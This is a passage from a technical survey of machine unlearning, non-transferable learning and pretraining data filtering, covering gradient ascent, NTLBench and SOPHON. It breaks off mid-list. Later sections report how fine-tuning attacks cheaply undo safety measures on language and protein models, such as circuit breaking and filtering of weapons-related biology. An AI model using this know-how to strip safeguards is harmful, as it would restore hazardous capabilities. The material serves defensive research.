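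KLoM catches a failure that membership inference can miss. A model that gives the same output for every image passes a membership test. Georgiev and colleagues found that gradient ascent could reduce one membership inference attack to nearly 50% accuracy just by lowering the model's validation accuracy by 20%. KLoM would penalise that model because it behaves unlike a retrained one.

Most of the runs in *Ascent Fails to Forget* either stayed close to the original model or broke it. For the images most aligned with the first component, no setting made visible progress. For random images, some ascent runs moved closer to the retrained models on the forget set but damaged the rest of the model. The best results came from a set aligned with the second component, where some runs with retain steps improved the forget score without damaging the rest of the model. But these runs took about a quarter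 as much compute as retraining to forget 0.2% of the data.

A few ascent runs appeared to succeed when there were only ten random images to forget. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues call this the "Ascent Forgets Illusion", because someone who tries enough settings and picks the best one by its final scores will probably find one that looks good. They therefore report every run.

Georgiev and colleagues had earlier chosen the best setting for each forget set, judged by how well the forgotten images matched retraining. These are the resulting models' accuracies:

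| Images to forget | Gradient ascent | SCRUB | Retrained reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 random | 88.5% | 88.4% | 88.5% |
| 500 random | 88.3% | 87.6% | 88.3% |
| 100 from one end of the first component | 88.1% | 82.0% | 88.5% |
| 500 from both ends of the first component | 84.2% | 85.7% | 88.4% |
| 100 from one end of the second component | 88.3% | 81.6% | 88.4% |
| 500 from both ends of the second component | 10.9% | 85.4% | 88.5% |

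In the last row, the setting whose results on the forgotten images came closest to those of retraining reduced the model to chance accuracy across the ten categories. High accuracy in this table does not show that a method worked, because a model that hardly changed also keeps its accuracy.

### Random forget sets

To a retrained reference, a randomly chosen forget set is just new data. Its accuracy $A_F$ on that set should therefore be close to its accuracy $A_T$ on the whole distribution. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues apply a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality:

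$$\Pr\big(|A_F - A_T| \ge \epsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2|F|\epsilon^2}$$

where $|F|$ is the number of forget examples. With 1,000 of them, the chance that the two accuracies differ by 5 percentage points or more is at most $2e^{-5}$, or 1.35%. With 100 examples the bound is greater than 1, so it tells us nothing about a gap of that size.

A classifier with 88% accuracy should therefore still get about 88% of a large random forget set right after perfect deletion. If ascent drives that number towards zero, it has moved the model away from the one retraining would produce. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues also claim that degrading performance on a random forget set inevitably harms test performance. The inequality does not prove this, because it applies only to models that never trained on the forget set. A model can learn to fail on particular images as exceptions, as one trained with SCRUB largely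 did with a hundred images of one category.

### Moving the wrong way from the first step

Mavrothalassitis and colleagues also analyse a form of logistic regression that can be solved exactly. In the simplest case, the model has one weight $w$ and every example contributes the same loss, $e^{-w}$. A ridge penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}w^2$ discourages large weights. The original model minimises

$$e^{-w} + \frac{\lambda}{2}w^2$$

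and so does the retrained one, because removing some identical terms leaves their average unchanged. Setting the derivative to zero gives $we^w = 1/\lambda$. The solution is $w = W(1/\lambda)$, where $W$ is the Lambert function, defined as the inverse of $we^w$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, both weights are $W(10) = 1.75$, so the original model already matches retraining perfectly.

The joint objective subtracts the average loss on the forget set from the average loss on the retained data:

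$$e^{-w} - e^{-w} + \frac{\lambda}{2}w^2 = \frac{\lambda}{2}w^2$$

The objective's minimum is at $w = 0$, where every example lies on the decision boundary and the model has learned nothing. Stopping early would limit the damage, but every step leaves the model worse than if the developer had done nothing. Giving ascent a smaller weight $\rho$ doesn't solve the problem either. The solution is then $W((1-\rho)/\lambda)$, which is 1.68 for $\rho = 0.1$. When $\rho$ exceeds 1.037, the objective has no minimum and $w$ falls without limit. Alternating steps also move $w$ toward 0, although the curvature correction described in the previous section can stop $w$ from diverging.

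Models with more weights can fail in the same way when each example affects only one weight. With 90 retained examples and 10 to forget, descent-ascent moves a weight in the wrong direction if the number of forget examples affecting it is between 1.0% and 11.1% of the number of retained examples affecting it. Outside that range, the weight starts moving in the right direction, but above the range it then overshoots the value that retraining would give.

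### Damage that fine-tuning cannot repair

Ordinary training on retained data does not always repair the damage caused by gradient ascent. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues give a small example where it fails. The data are points on a line, four of them at $x = 4$, and the task is to forget two of those four.

| Position $x$ | Label | Original points | Points when retraining | Net points under descent-ascent |
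|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Negative | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | Positive | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | Negative | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | Positive | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The net count at $x = 4$ is zero because two points pull the model one way and two identical points push it back.

The classifier's score is $ax + bx^2$ plus a constant, and its sign decides the label. The score can cross zero at most twice, but the labels change three times from left to right, so the classifier must get at least one position wrong. The original model misclassifies only the single point at $x = 3$ and gets 13 of 14 right. A retrained model misclassifies the same point and gets 11 of 12 right. Under descent-ascent, the points at $x = 4$ no longer count, so the model misclassifies those instead. It appears to get all ten remaining points right, but two of the points it gets wrong at $x = 4$ are retained points.

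The loss has a separate minimum for each of these solutions. Fine-tuning on the retained data moves downhill from the model's current weights, so it settles in the nearby, worse minimum instead of reaching the better one.

Mavrothalassitis and colleagues accept that smaller ascent steps would avoid the exact cancellation, but argue that another dataset would then cause the same problem. For instance, if each ascent step were twice as large as a retain step, two retained points and one forgotten point at $x = 4$ would cancel. The example proves that permanent damage is possible, but not that it is common in large networks, where final retain epochs often restore accuracy. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers only simple models, though they expect larger ones to contain similar cases.

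### Why no stopping point suits every example

In the one-weight example there was nothing to forget. Usually the loss on some deleted examples should rise, but only to the level it would have in a model retrained without them. Georgiev and colleagues call the difficulty of finding that level the missing targets problem. After retraining, one deleted image might have a loss of 0.1 because many similar images remain, while an unusual image might have a loss of 3. If gradient ascent stops early enough for the first image, it will probably stop too early for the second.

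When SCRUB was run on CIFAR-10, its outputs on different images came closest to those of retrained models at different times, and many then moved away again as training continued. The rewind rule in the previous section chooses one checkpoint for the whole forget set, so it can't choose the best checkpoint for each image.

The same thing happens in linear regression. Georgiev and colleagues fitted a model with 400 weights to 100 examples, then tried to remove five of them. Descent-ascent approached the retrained solution quickly at first but then diverged. Less than 0.01% of the required change lay in directions that the retained examples could affect, so descent steps on those examples made almost no progress by themselves, apart from the slow effect of the ridge penalty. Ascent steps could move the model in the right directions, but nothing stopped them at the retrained solution.

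They estimated the targets by training 20,000 models on random halves of the data and using them to predict how removing any training image would change each output. They then fine-tuned the original model towards the outputs they predicted it would have had without the forget set. This took less than 5% of the computation of retraining, not counting the 20,000 models, which a developer can reuse for later requests. A method that estimated the effects with a thousandth of the computation gave worse results but still beat the earlier methods.

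### What makes a forget set difficult

Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, tested two possible causes of difficulty. One was entanglement, which they measured in the network's last internal representation before the classifier:

$$\text{ES} = \frac{V_r + V_f}{\frac{1}{2}\big(\|\mu_r - \mu\|^2 + \|\mu_f - \mu\|^2\big)}$$

$V_r$ and $V_f$ are the variances of the retained and forget representations, $\mu_r$ and $\mu_f$ are their means, and $\mu$ is the mean of all the data. The score is high when the variances are large and the two groups have nearly the same mean.

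The experiments used forget sets of 3,000 images with low, medium and high entanglement, and scored each method by $(1-\Delta_f)(1-\Delta_r)(1-\Delta_t)$, where the $\Delta$ terms are the differences in accuracy from the retrained reference on the forget, retained and test images. Every method did worse on highly entangled sets than on less entangled ones. Methods that train on wrong labels did especially badly, perhaps because teaching the network to label one cat a truck also changes its predictions for similar cats it should still recognise.

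The other cause was memorisation, which is how much an example's presence in training raises the chance that the model gets it right. Most methods had more trouble with highly memorised examples. When an example is not memorised, the original model and one retrained without it already give the same answer, so the best approach may be to do nothing. Wrong-label training had more trouble with less memorised examples, because it made the model fail on easy ones that a retrained model would still get right.

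Zhao and colleagues used this finding to improve several methods. They combined 1,000 images each of low, medium and high memorisation into one forget set. Fine-tuning on the retained data scored 0.85 out of 1 when they removed all 3,000 images at once and 0.94 when they removed the three groups in turn. Splitting the images at random instead lowered the score to 0.71. The best combination, which scored 0.965, left the least memorised images alone, used fine-tuning for the middle group and used wrong-label training for the most memorised.

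*Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) seems to contradict Zhao and colleagues by finding that memorised examples are easier to forget. Its experiments added random noise to the training inputs, which forced networks to memorise more, and the loss on the forget set then rose faster under ascent. Both results can be true because Zhao and colleagues measured closeness to retraining, while this paper measured how quickly the loss rose. It may be easy to make a model fail on a memorised example but hard to match the loss a retrained model would have on it. The finding about rising loss is more relevant to a developer who wants the model to fail.

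Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) varied a network's entanglement while keeping the data fixed, which neither study above did. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, they trained six language models of 254 million parameters on the same Wikipedia text. For part of the training, they let biology articles update only a small set of parameters. The longer they did this, the further apart the representations of biology and other subjects became. They then used three methods to suppress biology in each model.

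When the loss on biology had risen by 0.4, the least entangled models had about a quarter of the collateral damage of the most entangled one under two of the methods (RMU and the confidence-weighted ascent described earlier). Under the third, which pushes the weights away from their starting values, the damage was only about 1.3 times lower, and the margins of error overlapped. The damage was greater on articles about neighbouring subjects such as medicine and chemistry, partly because the retain steps didn't include them. The special training may have changed more than entanglement, but these results are still the most direct evidence that entanglement causes collateral damage. The runs stopped at about the loss of a model trained without biology, so they don't show what happens when a developer raises the biology loss further.

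### When unusual data is harder to delete

Theory leads to a different conclusion about which data is hard to forget. *The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* (Allouah, Kazdan and colleagues, 2024) compares forgetting data that resembles the retained data with forgetting data that may be completely different. Its method continues ordinary descent on the retained data, without any ascent on the forget data, and then adds random noise to the parameters to hide any remaining trace of the forget data.

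For similar data, they prove that a developer can delete on the order of $n\sqrt{\alpha}$ of the $n$ training examples while keeping the excess loss below $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is 0.01, that is a tenth of the dataset, up to a constant factor. This limit does not shrink as the model gains parameters.

A single outlier can make deletion much slower. Suppose a model estimates the average of 1,000 numbers. If 999 of them average zero and the last is a million, the estimate is 1,000. To delete the last number, the estimate has to move back to zero, which could take longer than retraining from a sensible starting point. To prevent this, Allouah and colleagues drop the largest and smallest gradient values at each step of the original training, so that outliers never have much influence. In one regression test with 1,000 examples, unlearning after ordinary training could take ten times as long as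 after this trimmed training.

These results concern how hard it is to match a retrained model, and they assume that the loss has a single minimum, which is not true of deep networks. The order may well be reversed for deliberate failure, because there are few directions in which to safely suppress data that resembles what the model should retain, and more for data that does not.

### Where the case against ascent stops

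In the KLoM results, the random-set bound and the logistic examples, the standard for ascent is how closely it reproduces retraining. A model that failed on every protected image could do badly by that standard, with a KLoM close to the maximum of 12, even though a licensor would count it as a success.

Some obstacles to deletion are also absent or smaller in deliberate failure. In the one-weight example, the retained and forgotten examples are identical, so no model could be right on one and wrong on the other. Photographs and drawings differ in ways that a network can detect, so the same parameters can predict well on one and badly on the other. The bound for random sets does not apply, because the protected data comes from a different distribution. Missing targets are also much less of a problem, because the developer can choose a target, such as equal probability for every label.

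Ascent can sometimes work even for deletion. *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) proves that a single ascent step of the right size approximately reproduces retraining in linear models and some two-layer networks. It also describes a setting where this step does not harm accuracy on new data. Choosing the size in advance avoids having to decide when to stop. In language-model pretraining, as noted earlier, plain ascent did better than the bounded alternatives.

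Entanglement matters for both goals, however, as the damage to biology in Glarou and Jaggi's models showed.

### Warning signs in the training curves

A developer can detect many of these problems by plotting the loss on protected data, retained training data and held-out retained data every few steps. The held-out data should include a separate group of examples that closely resemble the protected ones. In the biology experiment, these would be the articles on medicine and chemistry. The loss on this group can rise while the average over all retained data barely changes.

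If the protected and held-out retained losses stay flat and then jump together, the run probably has no stopping point where the model fails on the protected data but stays accurate elsewhere. A lower learning rate may reveal one. If it doesn't, the two kinds of data may be too entangled for that method. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues recommend testing how sensitive a result is to step size and stopping time. Georgiev and colleagues found that SCRUB's workable learning rates spanned less than a factor of ten on one forget set, so a setting that succeeds when nearby settings fail is suspect.

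The protected loss can also rise too far. For ten categories, an average loss well above 2.30 means the model is doing worse than uniform guessing. If the target is chance-level output, the developer should already have stopped. When the aim is to match retraining, the loss on unseen examples of the same kind is a better guide. Loss curves for individual protected examples are useful because the average can look right when half of them have overshot and half have barely changed.

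If the low point of the retained loss rises with every cycle, suppression is damaging the model faster than the retain steps can repair it. If the retained loss levels off above its starting value during the final retain steps, the model may be stuck in a worse minimum, as in the four-point example. Returning to an earlier checkpoint is then more promising than further fine-tuning. If the retained training loss recovers but the held-out loss stays high, this suggests that the model is memorising the retain set instead of regaining its general ability.

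Flat curves can be misleading when the goal is deletion. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues found that on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with many near-duplicates, the original and retrained models behaved almost identically on the forget set, even when it contained 10% of the training data. Almost any method that takes tiny steps will appear to succeed there, so they suggest measuring the gap between the two models before testing a method. They also propose estimating how strongly the forget examples influence the retained ones, to predict where ascent will do harm, but they have not yet tested this.

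## Image classifiers trained to fail on one domain

In non-transferable learning, the retained and protected images usually show the same categories in different forms. CIFAR-10 and STL-10, for example, are collections of small photographs of much the same animals and vehicles. An ordinary network trained on one collection classified 88.2% of that collection's test images correctly and 65.7% of the other's. The developer aims to keep the first number high and lower the second to about 10%, the accuracy of random guessing.

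### When the protected domain is known

The original method, by Wang and colleagues, starts with labelled images from both domains and divides the network into a feature extractor and a classifier that uses its output. Each update lowers the ordinary loss on retained images and, at the same time, raises the product of the loss on protected images and the distance between the two domains' representations, measured by maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). A cap on the product keeps it from dominating the update. In a simpler version without the distance, the cap takes effect once the protected loss reaches 10, when the model assigns the correct label a probability of about 0.00005.

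They included the distance because the output loss alone might change only the classifier. Someone with a few labelled protected images could then train a new classifier on features that still worked.

The tests covered five sets of digits, with every pair of sets used as retained and protected domains. Protected accuracy fell most for a network trained on MNIST-M, which places handwritten digits on varied backgrounds. The network classified 97.0% of plain MNIST digits correctly after ordinary training and 11.7% after training with the new method. Its accuracy on MNIST-M fell from 91.3% to 89.2%. Across all the pairs, protected accuracy fell by about 80% of its original value and retained accuracy by 1% to 2%.

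### When the developer has only retained data

If the protected domain is unknown, Wang and colleagues synthesise one from the retained images:

1. Train a generative adversarial network on the retained images. Here the generator produces an image of a requested category, and the discriminator also predicts the category.
2. Freeze the discriminator and train the generator to move its images away from the real ones, as measured in the discriminator's representations, up to a set distance. A classification loss keeps the requested category recognisable.
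3. Repeat this for five distances. At each distance, freeze successively larger parts of the generator, so that the images change in four different ways.
4. Use all the generated images as the protected domain and train as before.

On digits, this worked nearly as well as having the real protected images, with one exception. A network trained on computer-generated digits still classified 39.2% of MNIST digits correctly, compared with 60.4% after ordinary training and 10.7% when the developer had real MNIST images to train against. Presumably the generator never produced images close enough to handwriting.

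Later methods add variety in other ways. Hong and colleagues describe one that blurs, sharpens or solarises the retained images, and another that gives them random styles. A third searches for the small shifts in the retained distribution that would cause the highest loss.

An owner can also use synthesised domains to make a network work only on images that carry a secret mark. The network is trained to stay accurate on the marked images and to fail on the unmarked originals and on synthetic images, with or without the mark. One such network correctly classified 98.5% of marked MNIST digits and 11.6% of unmarked ones. But a network meant only for marked MNIST-M digits still correctly classified 42.7% of marked MNIST digits, so a customer who learned the mark could use the network on other data with some success by adding the mark.

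### Five methods on nine datasets

Hong and colleagues built the NTLBench benchmark to compare the original method (NTL) with four later ones when the protected domain is known. Like NTL, CUTI-domain and CUPI-domain push predictions on protected images away from the labels. H-NTL separates an image's content from its style, then trains the network to predict from the content of retained images and the style of protected ones. Style reveals little about an image's category, so predicting from it produces errors. The fifth method, SOPHON, simulates an attacker during training.

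The nine datasets have between two and six domains each, and the researchers paired each domain with the next. They trained a VGG-13, a fairly old and simple network, on 64-by-64-pixel images for up to 50 epochs. For each method, they tried five settings close to the published ones and kept the best.

On digits, on CIFAR and STL, and on VisDA, a set of objects in 12 categories, every method except SOPHON brought protected accuracy close to guessing and lost less than 5 points of retained accuracy. Two harder datasets gave very different results. Office-Home has 65 categories of object in four styles, such as clip art and product photographs, and DomainNet has 345 categories in six styles. Each cell gives retained accuracy, then protected accuracy:

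| Method | CIFAR and STL | Office-Home | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88.2%, 65.7% | 66.4%, 36.9% | 45.6%, 9.9% |
| NTL | 83.9%, 9.9% | 64.8%, 32.4% | 7.6%, 1.4% |
| CUTI-domain | 85.1%, 10.7% | 56.7%, 17.8% | 14.0%, 2.0% |
| H-NTL | 87.2%, 9.9% | 51.1%, 17.0% | 33.3%, 2.1% |
| CUPI-domain | 86.0%, 11.3% | 11.6%, 2.3% | 0.8%, 0.3% |

On Office-Home, NTL preserved nearly all the retained accuracy but barely reduced protected accuracy, while CUPI-domain suppressed both. On DomainNet, CUPI-domain reduced accuracy almost to chance everywhere. The ordinary network's protected accuracy on DomainNet was already only 9.9%, so there was little to suppress, and even H-NTL lowered retained accuracy by 12 points while lowering protected accuracy by 8.

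The benchmark's overall score can hide such failures because it averages retained accuracy with error on the protected domain. A network that fails on both domains still scores about 50 out of 100. On DomainNet, H-NTL scores 65.6, which is worse than the ordinary network's 67.9.

### Telling the domains apart

Hong and colleagues attribute the poor balance to the complexity of the datasets, but their experiments don't isolate a cause. Office-Home has only about 60 images per category in each style, so a shortage of data may contribute. The network may also represent the styles too similarly to treat them differently.

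Kawamura, Goto and colleagues (2025), in *Approximate Domain Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, found evidence for the second explanation in CLIP, a network trained on captioned images that recognises objects in many styles. Their motivating example was a self-driving car that should recognise real cars but ignore cars drawn on billboards. They first trained CLIP as usual on the retained styles while training it to give every class equal probability on the protected style. On Office-Home, accuracy was 80% on the retained styles and still 60% on the protected one.

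They then added losses that made the styles easier to separate in CLIP's representations, along with a component that adapts to each image. Protected accuracy fell to 36%, while retained accuracy fell only to 78%. In one test, a classifier that read CLIP's representations correctly identified an image's style 79% of the time, up from 31% under the simpler training. The new losses train that classifier directly, which accounts for some of the rise. The simpler training was adequate when the two domains were ImageNet photographs and sketches of the same categories. There, it cut protected accuracy to under 4%, on average across the two choices of protected domain.

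In those experiments, the developer had protected images of every category. Udupa, Harandi and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Vocabulary Domain Unlearning*, repeated the test with only some of the categories in the training data. On a smaller version of DomainNet, Kawamura and colleagues' method had a retained accuracy of 81.5% when trained on all the categories, but only 24.5% when trained on a quarter of them. Udupa and colleagues argue that the method shifts all representations by the average difference between two styles. With few categories, that average also reflects the objects' appearance, so the shift moves other objects' representations away from their correct labels.

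Their own method changes only the weights that matter more to the protected style than to the retained ones. For each weight $i$, it compares the average squared gradient on protected data, $F_p(i)$, with the same quantity on retained data, $F_r(i)$:

$$\rho_i = \frac{F_p(i) - F_r(i)}{F_p(i) + F_r(i)}$$

The method updates a weight only if $\rho_i$ exceeds 0.3, which means $F_p(i)$ must be at least 1.86 times $F_r(i)$. It updates those weights by combining gradient ascent with a loss that moves each protected image towards retained images of a different category.

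When trained on a quarter of the categories, this method had a retained accuracy of 75% on the smaller DomainNet, but protected accuracy was 34%, compared with 14% when training covered every category. On Office-Home, protected accuracy was still 53%. The method therefore avoids most of the damage, but the failure spreads only partly to objects that the network wasn't trained on in the protected style. The method also reduced accuracy outside these datasets. Making CLIP fail on paintings lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 63% to 49%, though the older method lowered it to 28%.

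### Bringing the protected domain back

Early tests suggested that non-transferable learning was hard to undo. Wang and colleagues trained a network to fail on CIFAR-10 images with a secret mark, then attacked it with six methods for removing watermarks. Accuracy on marked images was 14.8% before the attacks and between 12.9% and 15.0% after.

NTLBench covers fifteen attacks, grouped by what data the attacker has. Each attacker can change the whole network and has a tenth as many images as the developer used for training. Hong and colleagues report the results for CIFAR and STL.

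An attacker with only retained images can continue ordinary training on them. This had almost no effect on NTL, CUTI-domain and CUPI-domain, and it raised H-NTL's accuracy on the protected domain only to 16%. TransNTL, a more specialised attack, did much better by exploiting a side effect of non-transferable learning. NTL and CUTI-domain networks also do badly on slightly altered retained images, such as blurred ones, so the attacker trains the network to make the same predictions on altered images as on the originals. This repairs the network's tolerance for changes in appearance and also restores accuracy on the protected domain, without using any protected images. A developer can make the attack harder by training for the same consistency before release.

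The second kind of attacker has labelled protected images and fine-tunes either the whole network or only its last layer on them. The third has unlabelled protected images and uses source-free domain adaptation methods, which treat the network's own predictions as provisional labels or look for groups of similar images. Wang and colleagues had predicted that these methods would fail against their networks. Three of the six methods failed, but another raised accuracy on protected images to 52.8%.

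The table gives protected accuracy after the most successful attack of each kind. For comparison, the network with ordinary training had 65.7%.

| Method | Before attack | Retained images only | Labelled protected images | Unlabelled protected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTL | 9.9% | 44.3% | 37.8% | 52.8% |
| CUTI-domain | 10.7% | 61.0% | 15.9% | 63.8% |
| H-NTL | 9.9% | 63.7% | 53.3% | 42.1% |
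| SOPHON | 24.8% | 60.1% | 72.9% | 56.7% |
| CUPI-domain | 11.3% | 60.6% | 58.4% | 43.6% |

### Why labels seemed to make the attack weaker

Against CUTI-domain, fine-tuning on labelled protected images reached only 15.9% accuracy, while attacks that used less information reached more than 60%. An attacker with labelled images could ignore the labels and run the unlabelled attack, which would reach at least 63.8%. The 15.9% therefore reflects the four fine-tuning recipes in the benchmark and is very weak evidence of what the network had lost.

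Retained accuracy suggests that fine-tuning broke the CUTI-domain network before it could learn anything. In the run that reached 15.9%, the network's retained accuracy fell from 85% to 13%, and in another run retained and protected accuracy both ended near 10%. NTL's retained accuracy also fell sharply, to 24% in its best run. H-NTL kept 85% in its best run, but its protected accuracy rose to 53%.

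Fine-tuning may break these networks unusually easily. *When Data-Free Knowledge Distillation Meets Non-Transferable Teacher* (2025) describes how non-transferable learning maps protected images to a cluster far from the retained ones. Fine-tuning has to move that cluster a long way, which could easily disrupt the rest of the network if the steps are too large.

Other experiments also suggest that results depend on how the attacker fine-tunes the model. *Non-transferable Pruning* (2024), which introduced NTP, fine-tuned NTL and CUTI-domain networks at three learning rates and found that protected accuracy could be high at some of them. CUTI-domain did well when the attacker could retrain only the last layer, but badly when the attacker could update the whole network. In NTLBench, too, training a fresh last layer left protected accuracy below 17% for every method, so a developer who relied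 on that test alone would have approved all five.

A third set of experiments used a different network and far more protected data, and there an NTL network recovered almost completely. After 20 epochs of training on labelled CIFAR-10 images, it reached 84.4% accuracy, compared with 84.8% for an unprotected network.

A successful attack proves that recovery is possible with the resources it used, but a failed one may only mean that the attacker chose a poor attack or poor settings. CUTI-domain is the most resistant of the five methods to labelled fine-tuning, but the second weakest when each method is judged by the best attack against it. By that measure, NTL is the most resistant, at 52.8%. One more attack or a better learning rate could change this ranking too.

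### SOPHON and simulated attacks

Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *SOPHON*, wanted fine-tuning on the protected domain to take at least as much effort as training a new network. Their method alternates between two phases:

1. Make a copy of the network and fine-tune it on labelled protected images for 50 steps, as an attacker would. After each step, measure the suppression loss on other protected images. Add up these losses and use them to update the original network.
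2. Take one ordinary step on retained images.

The suppression loss looks ahead to the fine-tuned copies:

$$L_{\text{sim}}(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \gamma_{i,k}\, L_f(\theta_{i,k})$$

Here $\theta_{i,k}$ is the copy after $k$ steps of the $i$th simulated attack, and $\gamma_{i,k}$ is a weight. Computing the exact gradient would require tracking how every later step depends on the starting parameters. To save computation, Deng and colleagues apply the gradient from each copy directly to the original. They use the Adam optimiser for the simulated attacks and draw the learning rate and batch size at random, so that the network doesn't become resistant to only one training setup. Their default settings of 800 cycles and three attacks per cycle require 120,000 simulated steps for 800 retain steps.

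$L_f$ is either $-\log(1 - p_y)$ or divergence from uniform output, both described in the section on losses. The choice affects what the network can still learn. The first uses labels, so it could prevent the network from predicting race from photographs of faces but still let it predict gender. The second prevents any classification of those photographs.

Deng and colleagues started with a network trained on ImageNette, ten easily recognised categories from ImageNet, and used CIFAR-10 as the protected domain. Accuracy on ImageNette fell from 99.6% to 96.2%. After an attacker fine-tuned the network for 20 epochs, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was between 10% and 15%, depending on which layers the attacker reset or updated. A network trained from scratch reached 62.7% in the same number of epochs.

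The default attack used gradient descent with momentum. With three optimisers that adapt their step sizes, accuracy was still rising after 20 epochs, so Deng and colleagues continued for another 30. Accuracy reached 78.8% with Adadelta and 75.6% with Adam, the optimiser they had simulated. The extended attacks lasted about 12,500 steps, compared with 50 in the simulated ones. These results were 10 to 13 points better than training from scratch with the same optimisers, but took about ten times as many epochs. SOPHON delayed the attacker considerably but didn't remove the advantage of starting from the pretrained network.

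SOPHON did much worse in NTLBench. On CIFAR and STL, retained accuracy was 69.5%, almost 19 points below ordinary training, and protected accuracy was already 24.8% before any attack. Labelled fine-tuning, the attack that SOPHON simulates, then raised protected accuracy to 72.9%, the highest figure for any method.

The type of network probably doesn't explain the difference, because Deng and colleagues also tested a VGG and its protected accuracy was only 18% after 20 epochs. Training time might explain it, since Hong and colleagues note that SOPHON needs an extremely large number of epochs. The task was also different. ImageNette and CIFAR-10 have different categories, and the original network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 9.3% before SOPHON changed it, so SOPHON only had to stop the network from learning a new task. In NTLBench, both domains have the same categories, so SOPHON had to remove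 an ability that ordinary training on the retained images keeps rebuilding.

Some researchers try to slow fine-tuning without simulating it. In *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025) make the protected loss much steeper in some directions than in others, which can slow gradient descent. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) argue that this isn't enough, because fine-tuning can still progress quickly if the protected loss has a large gradient at the released parameters.

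## Suppressing a subject during pretraining

Ordinary training can keep rebuilding an ability that a developer wants to suppress, as may have happened with SOPHON in NTLBench. A developer who trains a language model from scratch can weaken this effect by removing text about the protected subject from the training data. Glarou and Jaggi's method, DETER, does this and then uses some of the removed documents for suppression steps. Comparing DETER with filtering alone helps show how much protection those steps add.

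### Filtering out whole documents

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens and tried to filter out biology text that could help with weapons. Their filter first searched each document for terms on a blocklist, and about 92% of the pretraining documents passed. A small classifier could then check the rest, but the strictest version skipped this step and removed every document the blocklist had caught. The whole filter used less than 1% of the training compute.

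They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option questions about biology related to weapons. Always choosing the longest option scores 46% on it, so they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a second format, the model scored each answer without the others in the prompt. The filtered models performed at chance in this format, and their general knowledge showed no visible loss.

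The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant papers, more than ten times what the defences applied after pretraining could withstand. The strongest of those defences was circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its representations of harmful text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. Those articles teach almost nothing about weapons biology, so the circuit-broken models must still have held the knowledge, while the filtered models had little to recover. Here missing information came with slow recovery, but the one-step example from Rosati and colleagues showed that it doesn't always.

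A model pretrained on filtered data could still use a passage that contained the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but not when the attacker also fine-tuned the model.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried teaching their models false biology. They had another language model rewrite the weapons-related documents, once with errors a layperson would miss and once with radical changes, and mixed the results into the last stage of pretraining. This did not convincingly improve on filtering alone. Training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because even false text about biology helped the models guess better.

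An attacker with the right data can undo filtering cheaply. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one of the fine-tuning runs in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50 in computing time. The data may cost more. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and that truly hazardous material would be harder to assemble.

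Maiwald and colleagues also tested filtering on protein models. They trained models of up to 3 billion parameters to predict hidden amino acids, and left viral proteins out of the training data. This made the models, especially the larger ones, worse at predicting viral proteins but hardly affected their performance on other proteins. Retroviruses, the family that models trained on unfiltered data predicted best, accounted for about three quarters of the decline in the largest model. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance for at most about $80.

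### Filtering individual tokens

Removing whole documents also throws away useful text. In the corpus that Rathi and Radford used, only about half of the tokens in documents classified as medical were medical. Medical text would also remain in the other documents, because only 23% of all documents had no medical tokens.

Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens in two ways. Loss masking keeps medical tokens in the model's context but doesn't train the model to predict them. Removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the token never appears in the model's input. To find these tokens, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into more interpretable features. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one.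 A small classifier trained on these labels needed little enough compute to run over the whole corpus.

When Rathi and Radford compared filters that raised medical loss equally, filtering tokens harmed performance on biology less than filtering documents did. The advantage grew with model size. An unfiltered model needed a 7,000th of the computation to match the medical loss of their largest token-removal model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, and about a 30th to match that of document filtering. After chat training, one of the token-filtered models listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes of botulism.

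The factor of 7,000 measures how badly the model performs at release, and recovery is much easier than one would expect from that figure. At 1.8 billion parameters, an attacker needed 13 times as many tokens to undo token removal as to undo RMU, the method that steers protected representations towards a random vector. Undoing loss masking took three times as many tokens as undoing RMU, and undoing document filtering took one and a half times as many. Masking may be weaker than removal because a model that reads medical words as context can still form useful representations of them.

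Filtering depends heavily on the classifier's accuracy. When Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of its labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing more text, which catches more of the medical content but somewhat lowers performance on everything else.

### How DETER works

Glarou and Jaggi trained models with 113 million, 224 million, 521 million and 1.03 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter. They had a language model label 50,000 documents as medical or not, then used the labels to train a simple classifier that scored the whole corpus. They counted human disease, anatomy, drugs, virology and neurology as medical, but not psychiatry, public health or animal medicine.

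Glarou and Jaggi set two thresholds on the classifier's scores. With the lower one, they removed the fifth of the text that scored as most medical. This caught 99% of the medical documents in a test sample, but more than half of the removed text wasn't medical. For suppression, they used only the top 5%, of which 94% was medical. They were stricter here because suppressing a biology document by mistake would train the model to get biology wrong.

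Training then repeats these steps:

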